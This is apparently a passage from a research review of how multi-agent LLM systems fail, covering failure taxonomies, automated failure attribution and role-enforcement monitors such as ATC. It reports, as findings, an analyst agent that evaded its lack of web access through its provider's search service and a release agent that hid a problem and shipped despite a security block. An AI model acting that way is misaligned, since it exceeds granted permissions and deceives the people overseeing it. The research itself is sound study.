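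*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) generates a separate list of failure types for each system. The list for a pipeline whose agents had different roles included 13 failure types concerning roles, while the list for a flat arrangement of a solver and a verifier included none. This suggests that the number of role failures a study can find depends on how many distinct roles the system has, but it doesn't show that the flat system had hidden role problems.

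The 400 runs in MAST's appendix include large differences in failures other than role disobedience. With the Qwen model, ChatDev's agents disobeyed their roles in 4 of 100 runs and MetaGPT's in 1. But ChatDev's agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 runs, compared with 3 for MetaGPT, and repeated steps in 96, compared with 35. Cemri and colleagues suggest that MetaGPT does better on such failures because it builds standard operating procedures into its agents' work. This may be right, but the two systems differ in many other ways. MetaGPT also had missing or incomplete verification in more runs, 51 compared with 16 for ChatDev, which has separate phases for review and testing.

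By a rough calculation, the share of MAST's labels due to roles could be anywhere from about 1.5% to somewhere below 51%. The lower figure counts only open breaches of a role. Adding every case of repeated steps, late stopping, early stopping, missing clarification and missing verification brings the total to 50.8%, which is certainly too high because a single agent can also repeat steps or stop too early. The 1.5% figure is decent evidence that capable models seldom violate a clear role, but it is very weak evidence of how much harm a vague role does.

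An experiment could narrow the range. Researchers would run the same tasks with the same model, tools and number of agents, and with prompts of equal length. In one version each duty would belong to one agent, and in the other every agent would have all the duties. If roles matter little, the success rates should be similar. If vague roles have hidden costs, the team with separate duties should repeat less work and miss fewer checks, even though it may disobey its roles *more* often, because it has more rules to break. (The changes that Cemri and colleagues made to ChatDev can't settle this, since they improved the instructions for checking as well as the roles.)

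Relabelling the existing traces would take less work. For each missed check or late stop, a reader could look at the prompts and record whether the duty belonged to one agent, several or none. Successful runs would need the same labels, because many of them may also have duties assigned to no agent. Counting how often each role's rules applied would also help, because four breaches would be a serious problem in ten opportunities but not in ten thousand.

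### What developers report

Developers' complaints offer another way to estimate the problem. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) collected 22,848 closed issues (bug reports, questions and requests) from 21 popular projects on GitHub. A model and then human reviewers narrowed these to 944 that concerned multi-agent systems. Where an issue described several problems, the researchers counted only the first.

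Role issues made up 3.8% of the total, or 36 cases. In 30 of them, the software failed to assign a valid role. The other six involved wrong labels in the records, such as a user's message labeled as the assistant's in the chat history. These are mostly software faults, which differ from the problem of giving several agents the same broad brief. Communication issues made up another 2.6%, most often because of badly formatted messages.

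Orchestration and execution was the largest category, at 22.0%. It included 62 coordination or handoff failures, more than the role and communication categories combined. Memory and shared state problems made up 14.7%, including 42 cases of lost context and 36 in which agents had inconsistent information. Adding these three types of failure to the role and communication issues gives about 21% of all issues. That count is generous, since lost context may be an ordinary memory bug, but it shows that the share depends heavily on where the researchers draw the category boundaries.

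Rehman and colleagues also classify some role problems under other headings. One developer asked why an agent could use another agent's tools, which they classify as a tool issue. Another complained that a group chat kept calling every available agent after one had already answered, which they classify as a performance issue.

Bug reports probably undercount failures caused by vague roles. People usually file an issue when they think the project's maintainers can fix the problem. A developer whose own prompts gave three agents the same job would have less reason to file one, and might not know that the prompts were the cause.

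### Do the figures hold for newer models?

MAST's runs used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best available. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models won't be enough to eliminate the failures, but the choice of model still makes a large difference. In *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026), Magentic-One, one of the seven systems in MAST, solved 18% of a set of software bugs with Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort and 62% with Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. On customer service tasks, success rose from 72.5% to 98.3%. Failure counts from the GPT-4o period are therefore a poor guide to how often current systems fail, though they may still be a reasonable guide to how those systems fail.

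*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to the controller of an agent system running on Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Repeating steps was still the most common failure with all three models. Incorrect verification best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The paper's overall percentages are identical to MAST's, so only the comparison between models should count as new evidence. Since repetition is so common in a controller, unclear roles probably explain only part of the repetition in teams.

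### Teams with private information

Newer systems also use arrangements that MAST did not cover. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that work for different people or organisations and can't see one another's files. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, sales, security incidents and contract negotiations. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent ran in its own container and could reach the others only by message.

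Shekkizhar and colleagues tagged events in the traces automatically, grouped them into failure types by hand, and checked important claims against logs of what the agents had done. They identified 20 failure modes. Seven have no counterpart in MAST, and the other 13 are the same as a MAST mode or a variation on one. Three MAST modes (losing history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps) have no counterpart in the new list, although they make up about a fifth of MAST's labels. The researchers claim that their 20 failures occur, but they don't claim to have measured how often.

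Two of the failures concern delegation. In one, *delegation without integration*, an agent asks for help but doesn't use the answer. In one run, a coordinator asked a legal specialist whether a customer's discount had been reviewed. The specialist sent a record that approved the discount on conditions, including a 7% cap on the renewal price. The coordinator never passed the record to the agent in charge of the customer database, so the final entry left out the conditions. The closest label in MAST is ignoring another agent's input, which accounts for only 1.9% of labels.

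*Scope distortion* occurs when a limit changes as one agent passes a task to another. Suppose a manager tells an agent to renew a contract for at most $10,000, and that agent passes the task to a second agent but leaves out the limit. If the second agent pays $12,000, it has followed the instructions it received. An annotator using MAST would probably label this as disobeying the task, but that label doesn't show where the limit was lost. In a related failure, *lineage discontinuity*, the records don't link the final action to the instruction that authorised it, so it is impossible to trace where the limit was lost.

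The agents were also poor at working out who could help them. Some wrote that a document was unavailable without asking the agent on their list that had it. One lead agent read the list of its peers and decided that they had "no role in this deliverable". Whether a lead contacted its peers depended mostly on whether the task named the documents they held, and job titles in a directory were not enough to prompt contact.

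No agent in the 2,500 runs went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, and checks took place only when the scenario's rules forced them. By this standard, which is stricter than MAST's, verification was missing or incomplete in every run. In MAST, missing or incomplete verification makes up 8.2% of the labels.

The closest match to disobeying a role was an analyst agent that got around its lack of web access. It found that its model provider's own service would search the web for it, and used that to answer the question. This breach of permissions is quite different from CAMEL's agents swapping roles.

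Clear roles did not prevent every failure either. In one scenario, a security agent had to review a software release and a release agent had to decide whether to ship it. The release agent had private instructions to cover up a problem, and it refused to share a file that the security agent needed. The security agent filed a decision to block the release, but nothing in the system enforced that decision, and the release agent shipped the software anyway.

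## How reliably can the responsible agent be identified?

An expert needs about half an hour to find the responsible agent in a real failed run, and is often unsure of the answer. Software is much faster but makes more mistakes. On the main benchmark, the best recent method names the right agent in about 70% of failures. It finds the right step in half of the short runs but only a third of the long ones.

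### How experts labelled the failures

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each of 126 runs, an algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled a team for that task, choosing the agents' names, prompts and tools. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, which has five hand-designed agents specialising in jobs such as browsing the web or reading local files. The tasks were questions from GAIA and a similar benchmark, AssistantBench.

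Three experts divided the runs. For each run, they named a single agent and step, explained the mistake and noted whether they were sure. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, and checked one another's labels. The work took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. They often had to revisit the websites an agent had used to see whether the agent had missed the information or the site had never contained it. Each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their initial labels. The final labels are therefore judgments reached partly through discussion, and a method that disagrees with one isn't necessarily wrong.

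### Three simple methods

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a language model, mainly GPT-4o, could do the same job. They tried three ways of showing it the log:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

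Giving a model the whole log at once includes the run's outcome, which helps it choose the agent, but language models often have trouble finding one detail in a long text. Going step by step gives the model less text to examine at once, but it must judge each step without the later ones. It may stop at a mistake that another agent later repaired. In the revenue example, it might also accept "2024 revenue: $32 million", because nothing earlier in the log contradicts it. Binary search can't recover from a wrong choice. A 60-step log needs about six choices, and if each is right 80% of the time (an invented figure), all six are right only 26% of the time.

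The all-at-once method was best at identifying the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and the step-by-step method was best at identifying the step, with 14.2%. Both figures are averages over the two parts of the dataset, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task. Random guessing, averaged over the two parts in the same way, finds the agent 20.6% of the time and the step 11.6% of the time. The best step score was therefore barely better than chance, and the all-at-once method's step score, 8.7%, was worse than chance.

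Even the agent score of 53.5% is less impressive than it looks. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Chen and colleagues also found that agents that browse the web or edit code were responsible for roughly half of the failures in a later dataset, and they report a similar pattern in Who&When. A rule that always blamed such an agent might therefore come fairly close to 53.5% without reading the log.

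A prediction close to the error can still save a developer time. On the Magentic-One logs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the labelled error 43% of the time. But in tests with a small model, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many predictions on these logs were more than 30 steps away.

### How a causal method finds the error

Simple methods ask a model to identify a bad step. But some bad steps are harmless, and the most obvious one may only be the result of an earlier mistake. Causal methods try to work out which steps depended on which others.

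*DCFA* illustrates its method with a run in which a user asked which character was missing from a program in Unlambda, a programming language. The right answer was a backtick, but after 15 steps, a team with a coordinator, a web agent and an assistant answered "k".

DCFA first gives the whole log to a language model, which lists every step that may contain a mistake. At step 8, the web agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators, and at step 9 the coordinator passed them on without checking them.

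Next, DCFA builds a dependency graph, in which each step is a point and arrows show which steps led to which. DCFA draws an arrow from an earlier step $p$ to a later step $q$ only if, according to the model, $q$ would not have happened without $p$ and $p$ was enough to make $q$ likely. The model then uses the log, the list of mistakes, the graph and the correct answer to choose a first suspect, which in this case was step 9.

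The last stage tests the suspect's neighbours in the graph. The model writes a corrected version of the whole log. For each step $i$, DCFA joins the corrected version of steps 1 to $i$ to the original version of the remaining steps, and the model predicts what final answer would result. $S(i)$ measures how close that answer is in meaning to the correct one. The value of correcting step $i$ is

$$\Delta S(i) = S(i) - S(i-1)$$

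DCFA starts at the suspect and follows the arrows in either direction, moving each time to the neighbour with the highest value, until no neighbour improves the answer. The model then picks the decisive error from the steps visited. Here it picked step 12, where the assistant had made up an answer from the incomplete definitions.

At no point does DCFA rerun the agents, so the arrows, corrections and predicted answers are all a model's guesses. The scoring may also favour late steps. If DCFA corrects only steps 1 to 8, the made-up answer at step 12 stays in the log, and the predicted answer will probably still be "k". In reality, an assistant with complete definitions might have solved the problem, and in that case Zhang and colleagues' definition would put the blame on step 8. According to *DCFA*, correcting step 8 or step 9 would not have been enough, but this too is a model's prediction.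 (Closeness in meaning is also a crude measure when the answers are "k" and a backtick.)

DCFA still does much better than the simple methods. Across six models, it found the labelled step in an average of 44.8% of the CaptainAgent runs and 20.7% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 27.7% and 13.5% for the step-by-step method. Even with GPT-5, the all-at-once method found the labelled step in only two of the 58 Magentic-One runs. DCFA takes roughly 300 seconds per log, compared with 15 for the all-at-once method. It also needs the correct answer to the task, which developers have when they test a system but often lack when a customer reports a failure.

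### The best scores so far

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* introduces EMFA, which appears to have the highest step scores on Who&When among methods that are not given the correct answer. EMFA starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back through the steps that supplied its information. It then works forward and marks where each mistake entered, spread or was repaired. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Each search proposes at most two candidates, and a model judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

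The table gives the paper's figures for EMFA, the simple methods and CHIEF, an earlier causal method. All of them are percentages on the same labels and without the correct answer. (The figures for the simple methods differ a little from those of Zhang and colleagues.)

| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
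| All at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Step by step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Binary search | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

The improvement over the simple methods is large and probably real. EMFA's lead over CHIEF is much less certain. On the Magentic-One logs, EMFA identified the correct step in 19 of 58 logs and CHIEF in 17. With so few logs, the margin of error on EMFA's score is about 12 percentage points either way.

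Some scores reported for rival methods are also hard to confirm. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce four published methods and could not match the reported results. The EMFA paper reports a step score of 26.8% on the Magentic-One logs for one of them, ECHO. When the DCFA researchers rebuilt ECHO from its description and ran it on six models, it averaged 16.7%.

It is also odd that EMFA works best with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, since newer models should be at least as good at reading logs. On the CaptainAgent runs, its step score fell from 50% with GPT-4o to about 40% with each of three newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. EMFA's instructions may therefore be fitted to GPT-4o or to this benchmark. They include rules for dividing blame, for instance between an agent that wrote a plan and one that carried it out, and these rules could match the way these experts assign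 blame better than the way another team would.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation that attribution requires. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports a method that takes 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model's written answers, and is more accurate than such methods at identifying the responsible step. *ReCast* (2026) uses a model's internal representation of each step instead of asking the model for a verdict.

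### How much do full inputs help?

The Who&When logs contain the agents' outputs but not all of their inputs. If the revenue team's log contained only outputs, an investigator could see that agent C reported 56.25% but not whether C's input included the company's filing.

Chen and colleagues' TraceElephant dataset records each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. A small program between the agents and their language model copies every request and reply, so the log includes each agent's prompt, the exact history it received and the results of its tool calls. Separate metadata describes the team's configuration and design. The dataset has 220 failures, of which 85 come from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software bugs. For SWE-Agent, the labels assign blame to functions such as planning and tool use rather than to separate agents.

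Chen and colleagues tested a method in which a language model can look up the input and output of any step. With the full log and the correct answer to the task, the model named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. With only the outputs, it named the right agent 54% of the time and the right step 17% of the time. The paper's headline improvement of 76% is the relative size of this 13-percentage-point rise in step accuracy, which comes from the inputs and metadata together. The inputs matter more, since removing them alone cut step accuracy to 19%, while removing the metadata alone cut it to 23%.

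The researchers also reran the system from a suspected step, told it to avoid the suspected mistake, and watched the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. Given these results, a developer with limited time should probably record full inputs before building a system to replay runs.

These scores are not comparable with those on Who&When, because Chen and colleagues label the point of no return rather than the earliest decisive error. With the correct answer available, the all-at-once method found 28% of steps and the step-by-step method only 17%, the reverse of their order on Who&When. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step prompts became too long for the model, so the best simple method may depend on the log.

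### Does a failure have one culprit?

Every score so far is based on the assumption that one agent and one step are the right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) disputes this. Three experts independently labeled 289 runs from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, marking every step they thought helped cause the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by just one. Some of this disagreement reflects different views of how to do the task. One expert may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so they find fault with different steps.

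On this view, models have scored badly mainly because the benchmarks accept only one answer. The researchers ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them, asked each model three times, and ranked its answers by how often it gave them. They scored how well the two rankings matched, giving the most weight to the steps with the most agreement. A perfect match scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on the CaptainAgent runs, while a random ranking scored 0.13 and 0.31. Combining models from different developers gave better rankings than asking one model repeatedly.

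These results are a good reason to give developers a ranked list of candidates instead of a single answer. They are weaker evidence that experts disagree about which agent or step was most responsible, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. One who marked only the worst step and another who marked three could still agree on which was worst, and experts who marked different steps could still be blaming the same agent. When Chen and colleagues' experts had to choose one agent and one step under a written definition, their first independent labels had a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to Cohen's kappa) of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The open-ended question therefore probably caused part of the disagreement among In and colleagues' experts. But 0.64 is still well below perfect agreement, so no method can be expected to match every label.

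Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, give a different reason to doubt the single culprit. They studied errors that did not seem to decide the outcome on their own, and found them in 54% of successful runs and 75% of failed ones. In seven combinations of system and benchmark, they restarted runs at such an error, once with the step unchanged and once with a correction. For failed runs, the benefit of the correction is

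$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{unchanged})$$

In four of the seven combinations, the benefit was between 23 and 46 percentage points. Many of these supposedly minor errors therefore made a real difference. With Magentic-One, the benefit was only 4.9 points, which was within the margin of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections and is probably stronger than the models running the agents, so some of the benefit may come from its help rather than from removing the error.

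The reruns with nothing corrected may be even more important. On one set of maths problems, 42% of failed runs succeeded when the researchers reran them from the same point. Magentic-One runs that had originally succeeded did so again only 37% of the time. So a developer who corrects one step, reruns the system once and sees it succeed can't conclude that the step was decisive.

A more accurate test would measure how much a correction raises the chance of success by rerunning the task several times with the correction and several times without it. It would also allow for shared blame. In the revenue example, correcting A's figure might raise the chance of a correct report by 60 percentage points, and having C check the filing might raise it by 50. A developer could use both numbers, but a benchmark that accepts only one responsible agent would discard the second.

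### Do specialised roles make attribution easier?

Giving agents separate duties should make it easier to tell which one went wrong, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Magentic-One, which has five specialised agents, looks like a counterexample. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, no method found more than 8.77% of the decisive steps in its logs. Elsewhere in the study, they found 12.28% by using the all-at-once method to choose an agent and then searching only that agent's steps, and 13.79% with OpenAI's o1 model.

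The low scores probably have more to do with the length of the logs than with the agents' roles. The Magentic-One logs average 51.6 steps, compared with 8.7 for the CaptainAgent logs, so there are many more wrong steps to choose from. When the step-by-step method wasn't given the correct answer, its raw score was higher on the CaptainAgent logs, but that was slightly worse than chance, while its score on the Magentic-One logs was about twice as good as chance. Accuracy also fell as the Magentic-One logs got longer, and was close to zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps, although the agents had the same roles in all of them. Some of the extra length arises because Who&When splits the choice of the next agent into several steps. Chen and colleagues counted only 28.8 model calls per Magentic-One run.

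The comparison also lacks generalists, because CaptainAgent, too, gives its agents separate names, prompts and tools. TraceElephant doesn't include a team of agents with the same broad brief either. The method that looks up individual steps found 30.6% of the decisive steps for CaptainAgent, 30.8% for Magentic-One and 29.6% for SWE-Agent. Because these systems differ in their tasks and designs, the similar rates don't establish that the division of labour makes no difference.

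Specialised workers may also do little to help identify the responsible agent when the plan is at fault. In TraceElephant, Magentic-One's decisive errors were concentrated in the early steps, when the coordinator plans the task and assigns the parts. Attribution found only 8% of the errors in the first third of a run, compared with 52% in the last third. If a coordinator sends the web agent to the wrong site, the first visible failure is the web agent's fruitless search, even though that agent followed its instructions.

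Some indirect evidence favours fixed roles. *EAGER* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system whose tasks and structure are stable tends to fail in the same few ways. In one of the three systems studied, two types of failure accounted for 95% of the cases, and neither type occurred in the other two systems. Developers of such a system can compare a new failure with a library of old ones. But *EAGER* did not test whether this approach works less well for a team of generalists.

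*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, argues that how agents work together affects which failures can be attributed, and that earlier surveys have hardly explored this link. None of the studies above varies only the breadth of agents' roles, and there seems to be no published experiment that does.

A controlled comparison of specialists and generalists, which is also needed to measure the harm of vague roles, could fill this gap if researchers planted a known error at a random step in each run. They would then compare how often people and software found the error in specialist and generalist teams, using failed runs of similar length. Without a planted error, a low score would be hard to interpret because experts' labels may be less reliable for generalists. The researchers would also need to report how often each team repaired the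 error before it caused a failure, since overlapping checks may prevent some failures.

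## What makes a role definition strict, and does enforcing it help?

A role definition is strict if someone reading the agent's trace can tell whether the agent broke it. "Be accurate" is not strict, because a careful agent and a careless one may leave similar traces. "Compare each figure with the company's filing" is stricter, because the trace at least shows whether the agent opened the filing. A *role contract* defines a role as a list of checkable duties, permissions and prohibitions. An agent can still break its contract, so the designer must also decide what happens when it is about to do so.

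### What goes into a role contract

The table compares a vague brief for the checker in the revenue example with a role contract for the same agent. (Both are invented.)

| | Vague brief | Role contract |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Make sure the answer is accurate | Compare every figure in the draft with the filing for the year stated |
| Accepted inputs | Whatever the team has produced | The user's question, and a draft that names a source for every figure |
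| Required output | Comments or a better answer | For each figure, the page of the filing, the value there, and "match" or "no match" |
| Allowed tools | Any | Searching and reading filings |
| Prohibited acts | None | Changing a figure; approving a draft with an unchecked figure |
| Stopping condition | When the answer looks good | Every figure has a verdict, or one figure has failed twice |
| Whom to ask | Anyone | The retriever about a source; the system's owner about a figure that has failed twice |

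Suppose the retriever again labels the 2023 figure of $32 million as 2024, and the wrong growth rate reaches the user. Under the vague brief, a checker that read the paragraph and found it plausible has arguably done its job. The contract requires the checker's output to include an entry for the 2024 figure. If there is no entry, the checker skipped the check. If the entry gives $32 million as the value in the filing, the checker misread the filing or never opened it. If the entry gives $40 million and "no match", the checker did its job, and whatever sent the draft out anyway is at fault.

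Some existing prompts come close to this, such as the one Cemri and colleagues wrote for a verifier agent in a team that solves maths problems. The verifier must wait for a solution from each of the other two agents, and if one is missing, it must name the agent that should speak next. It may not rely on values that the other agents assumed. It must answer "None" if the problem lacks necessary information, and only the verifier can end the conversation. The prompt covers inputs, outputs, prohibitions and stopping, but it is vaguer about the duty itself, which is to "critically evaluate" the solutions.

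Software can enforce some lines of a contract, for example by giving the checker read-only access to filings or rejecting a verdict that has no page number. Fixed permissions also limit what *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls authority drift, where permission to inspect files turns into permission to edit them. But no access rule can make the checker compare two numbers properly. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) cites an older computer security principle that a monitor can enforce only policies it can check by watching the program run. A monitor can detect that the checker opened the filing, but someone or something still has to judge whether the checker read it correctly.

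### How Agent Trajectory Control works

Maliha and colleagues built Agent Trajectory Control (ATC), a program that checks each message against the sender's role and rewrites it before the other agents see it. Even a single message outside the sender's role counts as role drift. ATC needs only the text of the message, so it also works with commercial models whose internals developers can't access.

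If the checker proposes the message "The retriever should fetch the 2023 filing next, and then the calculator should redo the growth rate," it is planning rather than checking, even if the advice is good.

ATC first converts the message and its context into a vector $z$ of length 1. Before the run, the designer supplies a description of each role and examples of messages that fit it, and ATC uses these to build a set of directions for each role. Let $P$ be the projection onto the checker's directions and $Q$ the projection onto the directions of all the other roles. ATC then calculates

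$$D_{\text{out}} = \lVert z - Pz \rVert^2 \quad \text{and} \quad D_{\text{leak}} = \lVert Qz \rVert^2$$

$D_{\text{out}}$ is roughly the share of the message that lies outside the checker's role, and $D_{\text{leak}}$ is the share that resembles the work of other roles. Some resemblance is normal because checkers and planners both reason about evidence.

The next score, $D_{\text{ling}}$, measures speech acts that the role doesn't allow. A classifier assigns the message a confidence score for each type of act, such as asserting, asking, verifying or delegating, and ATC adds up the scores for the disallowed acts. If the checker may not delegate and the classifier gives delegation a confidence of 90%, that adds 0.9. The last score, $D_{\text{logic}}$, counts breaches of the written contract, with one point for each prohibited behaviour in the message and one for each required behaviour that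 is missing.

The weighted sum is the role-drift energy:

$$E = \alpha D_{\text{out}} + \beta D_{\text{leak}} + \gamma D_{\text{ling}} + \delta D_{\text{logic}}$$

The weights are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.75. In a pilot study, Maliha and colleagues labelled agents' turns as stable or drifted and averaged the scores for each group.

| Turns | $D_{\text{out}}$ | $D_{\text{leak}}$ | $D_{\text{ling}}$ | $D_{\text{logic}}$ | $E$ |
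|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Drifted | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 1.47 |

For the drifted turns, the sum is $0.57 + 0.49 + 0.5 \times 0.36 + 0.75 \times 0.31$, or about 1.47. For the stable turns, it is $0.18 + 0.11 + 0.5 \times 0.07 + 0.75 \times 0.05$, or about 0.36.

Since $D_{\text{logic}}$ is a count, an average of 0.31 means that at most 31% of the drifted turns broke a written rule. A monitor that checked only the written contract would have missed at least 69% of them. ATC has to detect the rest from the kind of speech act and how much the message resembles the examples.

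ATC then works out what the message should have been like. It looks for a target vector $\hat{z}$ among the vectors $z'$ in the space $S$ of the checker's own directions:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_{z' \in S} \left( \lVert z' - z \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert Qz' \rVert^2 \right)$$

The first term keeps the target close to the original message, and the second steers it away from other roles, more strongly as $\lambda$ increases. A language model then rewrites the message to suit the target and the contract, though Maliha and colleagues don't explain how a model that reads only text uses the target, which is a vector. In one of their examples, an agent whose job was to update the team's memory wrote that the user should choose option B because it was cheaper. The rewritten message recorded that option B had the lowest cost and left out the advice.

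Finally, ATC scores the rewritten message. The algorithm then adds the message to the conversation whatever its new score, although Maliha and colleagues call this step a check before admission. They also point out that rewriting may not lower the energy. A message that still breaks the contract can therefore get through, and a developer who wants a guarantee would have to add a step that blocks such messages.

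ATC also acts only when an agent proposes a message. If no agent calls on the checker, the checker writes nothing and breaks no rule, so ATC can't detect that the check never took place.

### Does enforcement improve results?

Maliha and colleagues compared ATC with weaker kinds of control on EntCollabBench, a set of office workflows in which certain approvals must come from certain agents. Every team had the same role prompts, tools and turn limits. The table shows the percentage of workflows completed.

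| Control | Ten agents, same model | Twelve agents, mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 61.3 | 59.2 |
| Role prompts and a role field on each message | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| Fixed workflow | 68.1 | 66.8 |
| ATC | 74.6 | 76.4 |

Success rose with each stricter form of control, and a single agent did worst, at about 55%. ATC's lead over the fixed workflow grew from 6.5 to 9.6 points with the mixed team, which used at least five families of models and had two extra roles, a policy auditor and a domain specialist. Maliha and colleagues suggest that agents running on different models confuse their roles more often, so they benefit more from correction.

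When the researchers deliberately asked an agent to do another agent's job, the mixed team completed 70.8% of the workflows with ATC, 57.9% with the fixed workflow and 42.5% with role prompts alone. ATC also raised the ten-agent team's success rate at fixing real software bugs from 36.9% with the fixed workflow to 42.3%. The bug-fixing result is useful evidence because that benchmark tests only the final code, while EntCollabBench partly tests whether agents stay in their roles, which favors a method that enforces them.

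The main weakness of the comparison is that ATC rewrites every message and the other methods don't. Rewriting might improve messages even without any guidance about roles. Setting $\lambda$ to zero partly separates the two effects, because ATC still rewrites every message but doesn't steer it away from other roles. The mixed team's success then falls from 76.4% to 71.3%, so this steering does seem to help. But 71.3% is still 12 points better than role prompts alone, and some of that gain may come from rewriting.

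The measures of role-keeping are less informative than task success. ATC cut the mixed team's average energy from 0.29 with the fixed workflow to 0.11, but energy is the quantity that ATC is designed to reduce. An automated judge rated 93.5% of turns as consistent with the agent's role, up from 78.2%, though Maliha and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased.

Removing the written contract lowered the mixed team's success by 4.8 points, while removing the score for straying from the agent's own role lowered it by 8.2 points. This is a problem for accountability because the score is harder to explain than a breach of the contract. A developer can tell a customer that an agent approved a figure it hadn't checked, but saying that "57% of the message lay outside the role" explains very little.

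The overhead figures are puzzling. ATC reportedly needs only 5% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 14% more time than the fixed workflow. Rewriting every message should roughly double the number of model calls, but the average rises only from 12.4 per run with role prompts to 15.2 with ATC. The runs also reportedly generated over 100,000 tokens each, but the limit was 512 per turn, so 12.4 calls would produce at most about 6,300. Perhaps the token counts include text the models read, and the call counts leave out the rewrites. If the call counts are right, each of the twelve agents spoke about once per run, which is too little to show whether ATC prevents drift over a long conversation.

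Developers can reduce the overhead by rewriting only the worst messages. When ATC rewrote only those with an energy above 0.5, about a quarter of the total, the mixed team completed 71.3% of workflows. This achieved 70% of the full improvement over role prompts. To use ATC in a new field, someone must first write the contracts and example messages for every role. Maliha and colleagues recommend that developers report how long this takes, but don't give a figure of their own.

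The experiments also didn't test whether ATC makes failures easier to trace. It probably does in some ways, because it logs the original message, the scores and the rewritten version, so an investigator can see where an agent left its role. But the rewriting step can also cause failures. If it drops an important fact, the agent that wrote the original message made no mistake, and neither did the agents that relied on the new one. Since the results are recent and come from one group, they are better evidence that enforcement can work than of how much it usually helps.

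### What changed in ChatDev?

Cemri and colleagues raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points with two separate changes. The first, mentioned earlier, gave the chief executive agent the final say, but they also describe it as an improvement to role specifications alone.

The paper's appendix shows rewritten prompts for five agents. One line gives the chief executive the authority to end conversations. The other changes describe each agent's responsibilities more precisely, state who reports to whom, and tell the tester to cover edge cases instead of settling for "generic and superficial cases". The 9.4-point gain therefore reflects the whole set of changes, and the tester's new instructions might account for much of it. The appendix has no new prompt for the chief product officer, the agent that had been ending conversations too early.

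The second change, which the researchers call a "high-level task objective verification step", turned ChatDev's one-way process into a loop that ends only when the chief technology officer agent confirms that the program satisfies all the reviews, or after a maximum number of rounds. This is closer to an enforced role contract than the new prompts were, because one agent has the duty to decide when the work is finished, and the software keeps the run going until it does or the rounds run out. However, the loop also gives the team more rounds to improve the program, which could raise the success rate regardless of which agent makes the decision.

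Both gains come from just 32 programming tasks. ChatDev originally solved 8 of them, then 11 with the new prompts and 13 with the loop. Differences this small could easily be luck. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the gains were only 0.7 and 1.9 points.

The same researchers ran a larger test on 200 maths problems, with six repetitions, comparing the original two-agent AG2 team with a team of three specialists: a problem solver, a coder and the verifier described above. Using specialists raised accuracy from 84.75% to 85.5% with GPT-4, which was not statistically significant, and from 84.25% to 88.8% with GPT-4o, which was significant. But the original team did at least as well as the specialists when given a clearer prompt with a section on verification, scoring 89.75% with GPT-4 and 89.0% with GPT-4o. On these problems, telling an agent to check its work was at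 least as useful as creating a separate role for checking.

### When leaving a role raises the score

An agent can also improve the team's results by breaking its role. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained two small teams by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

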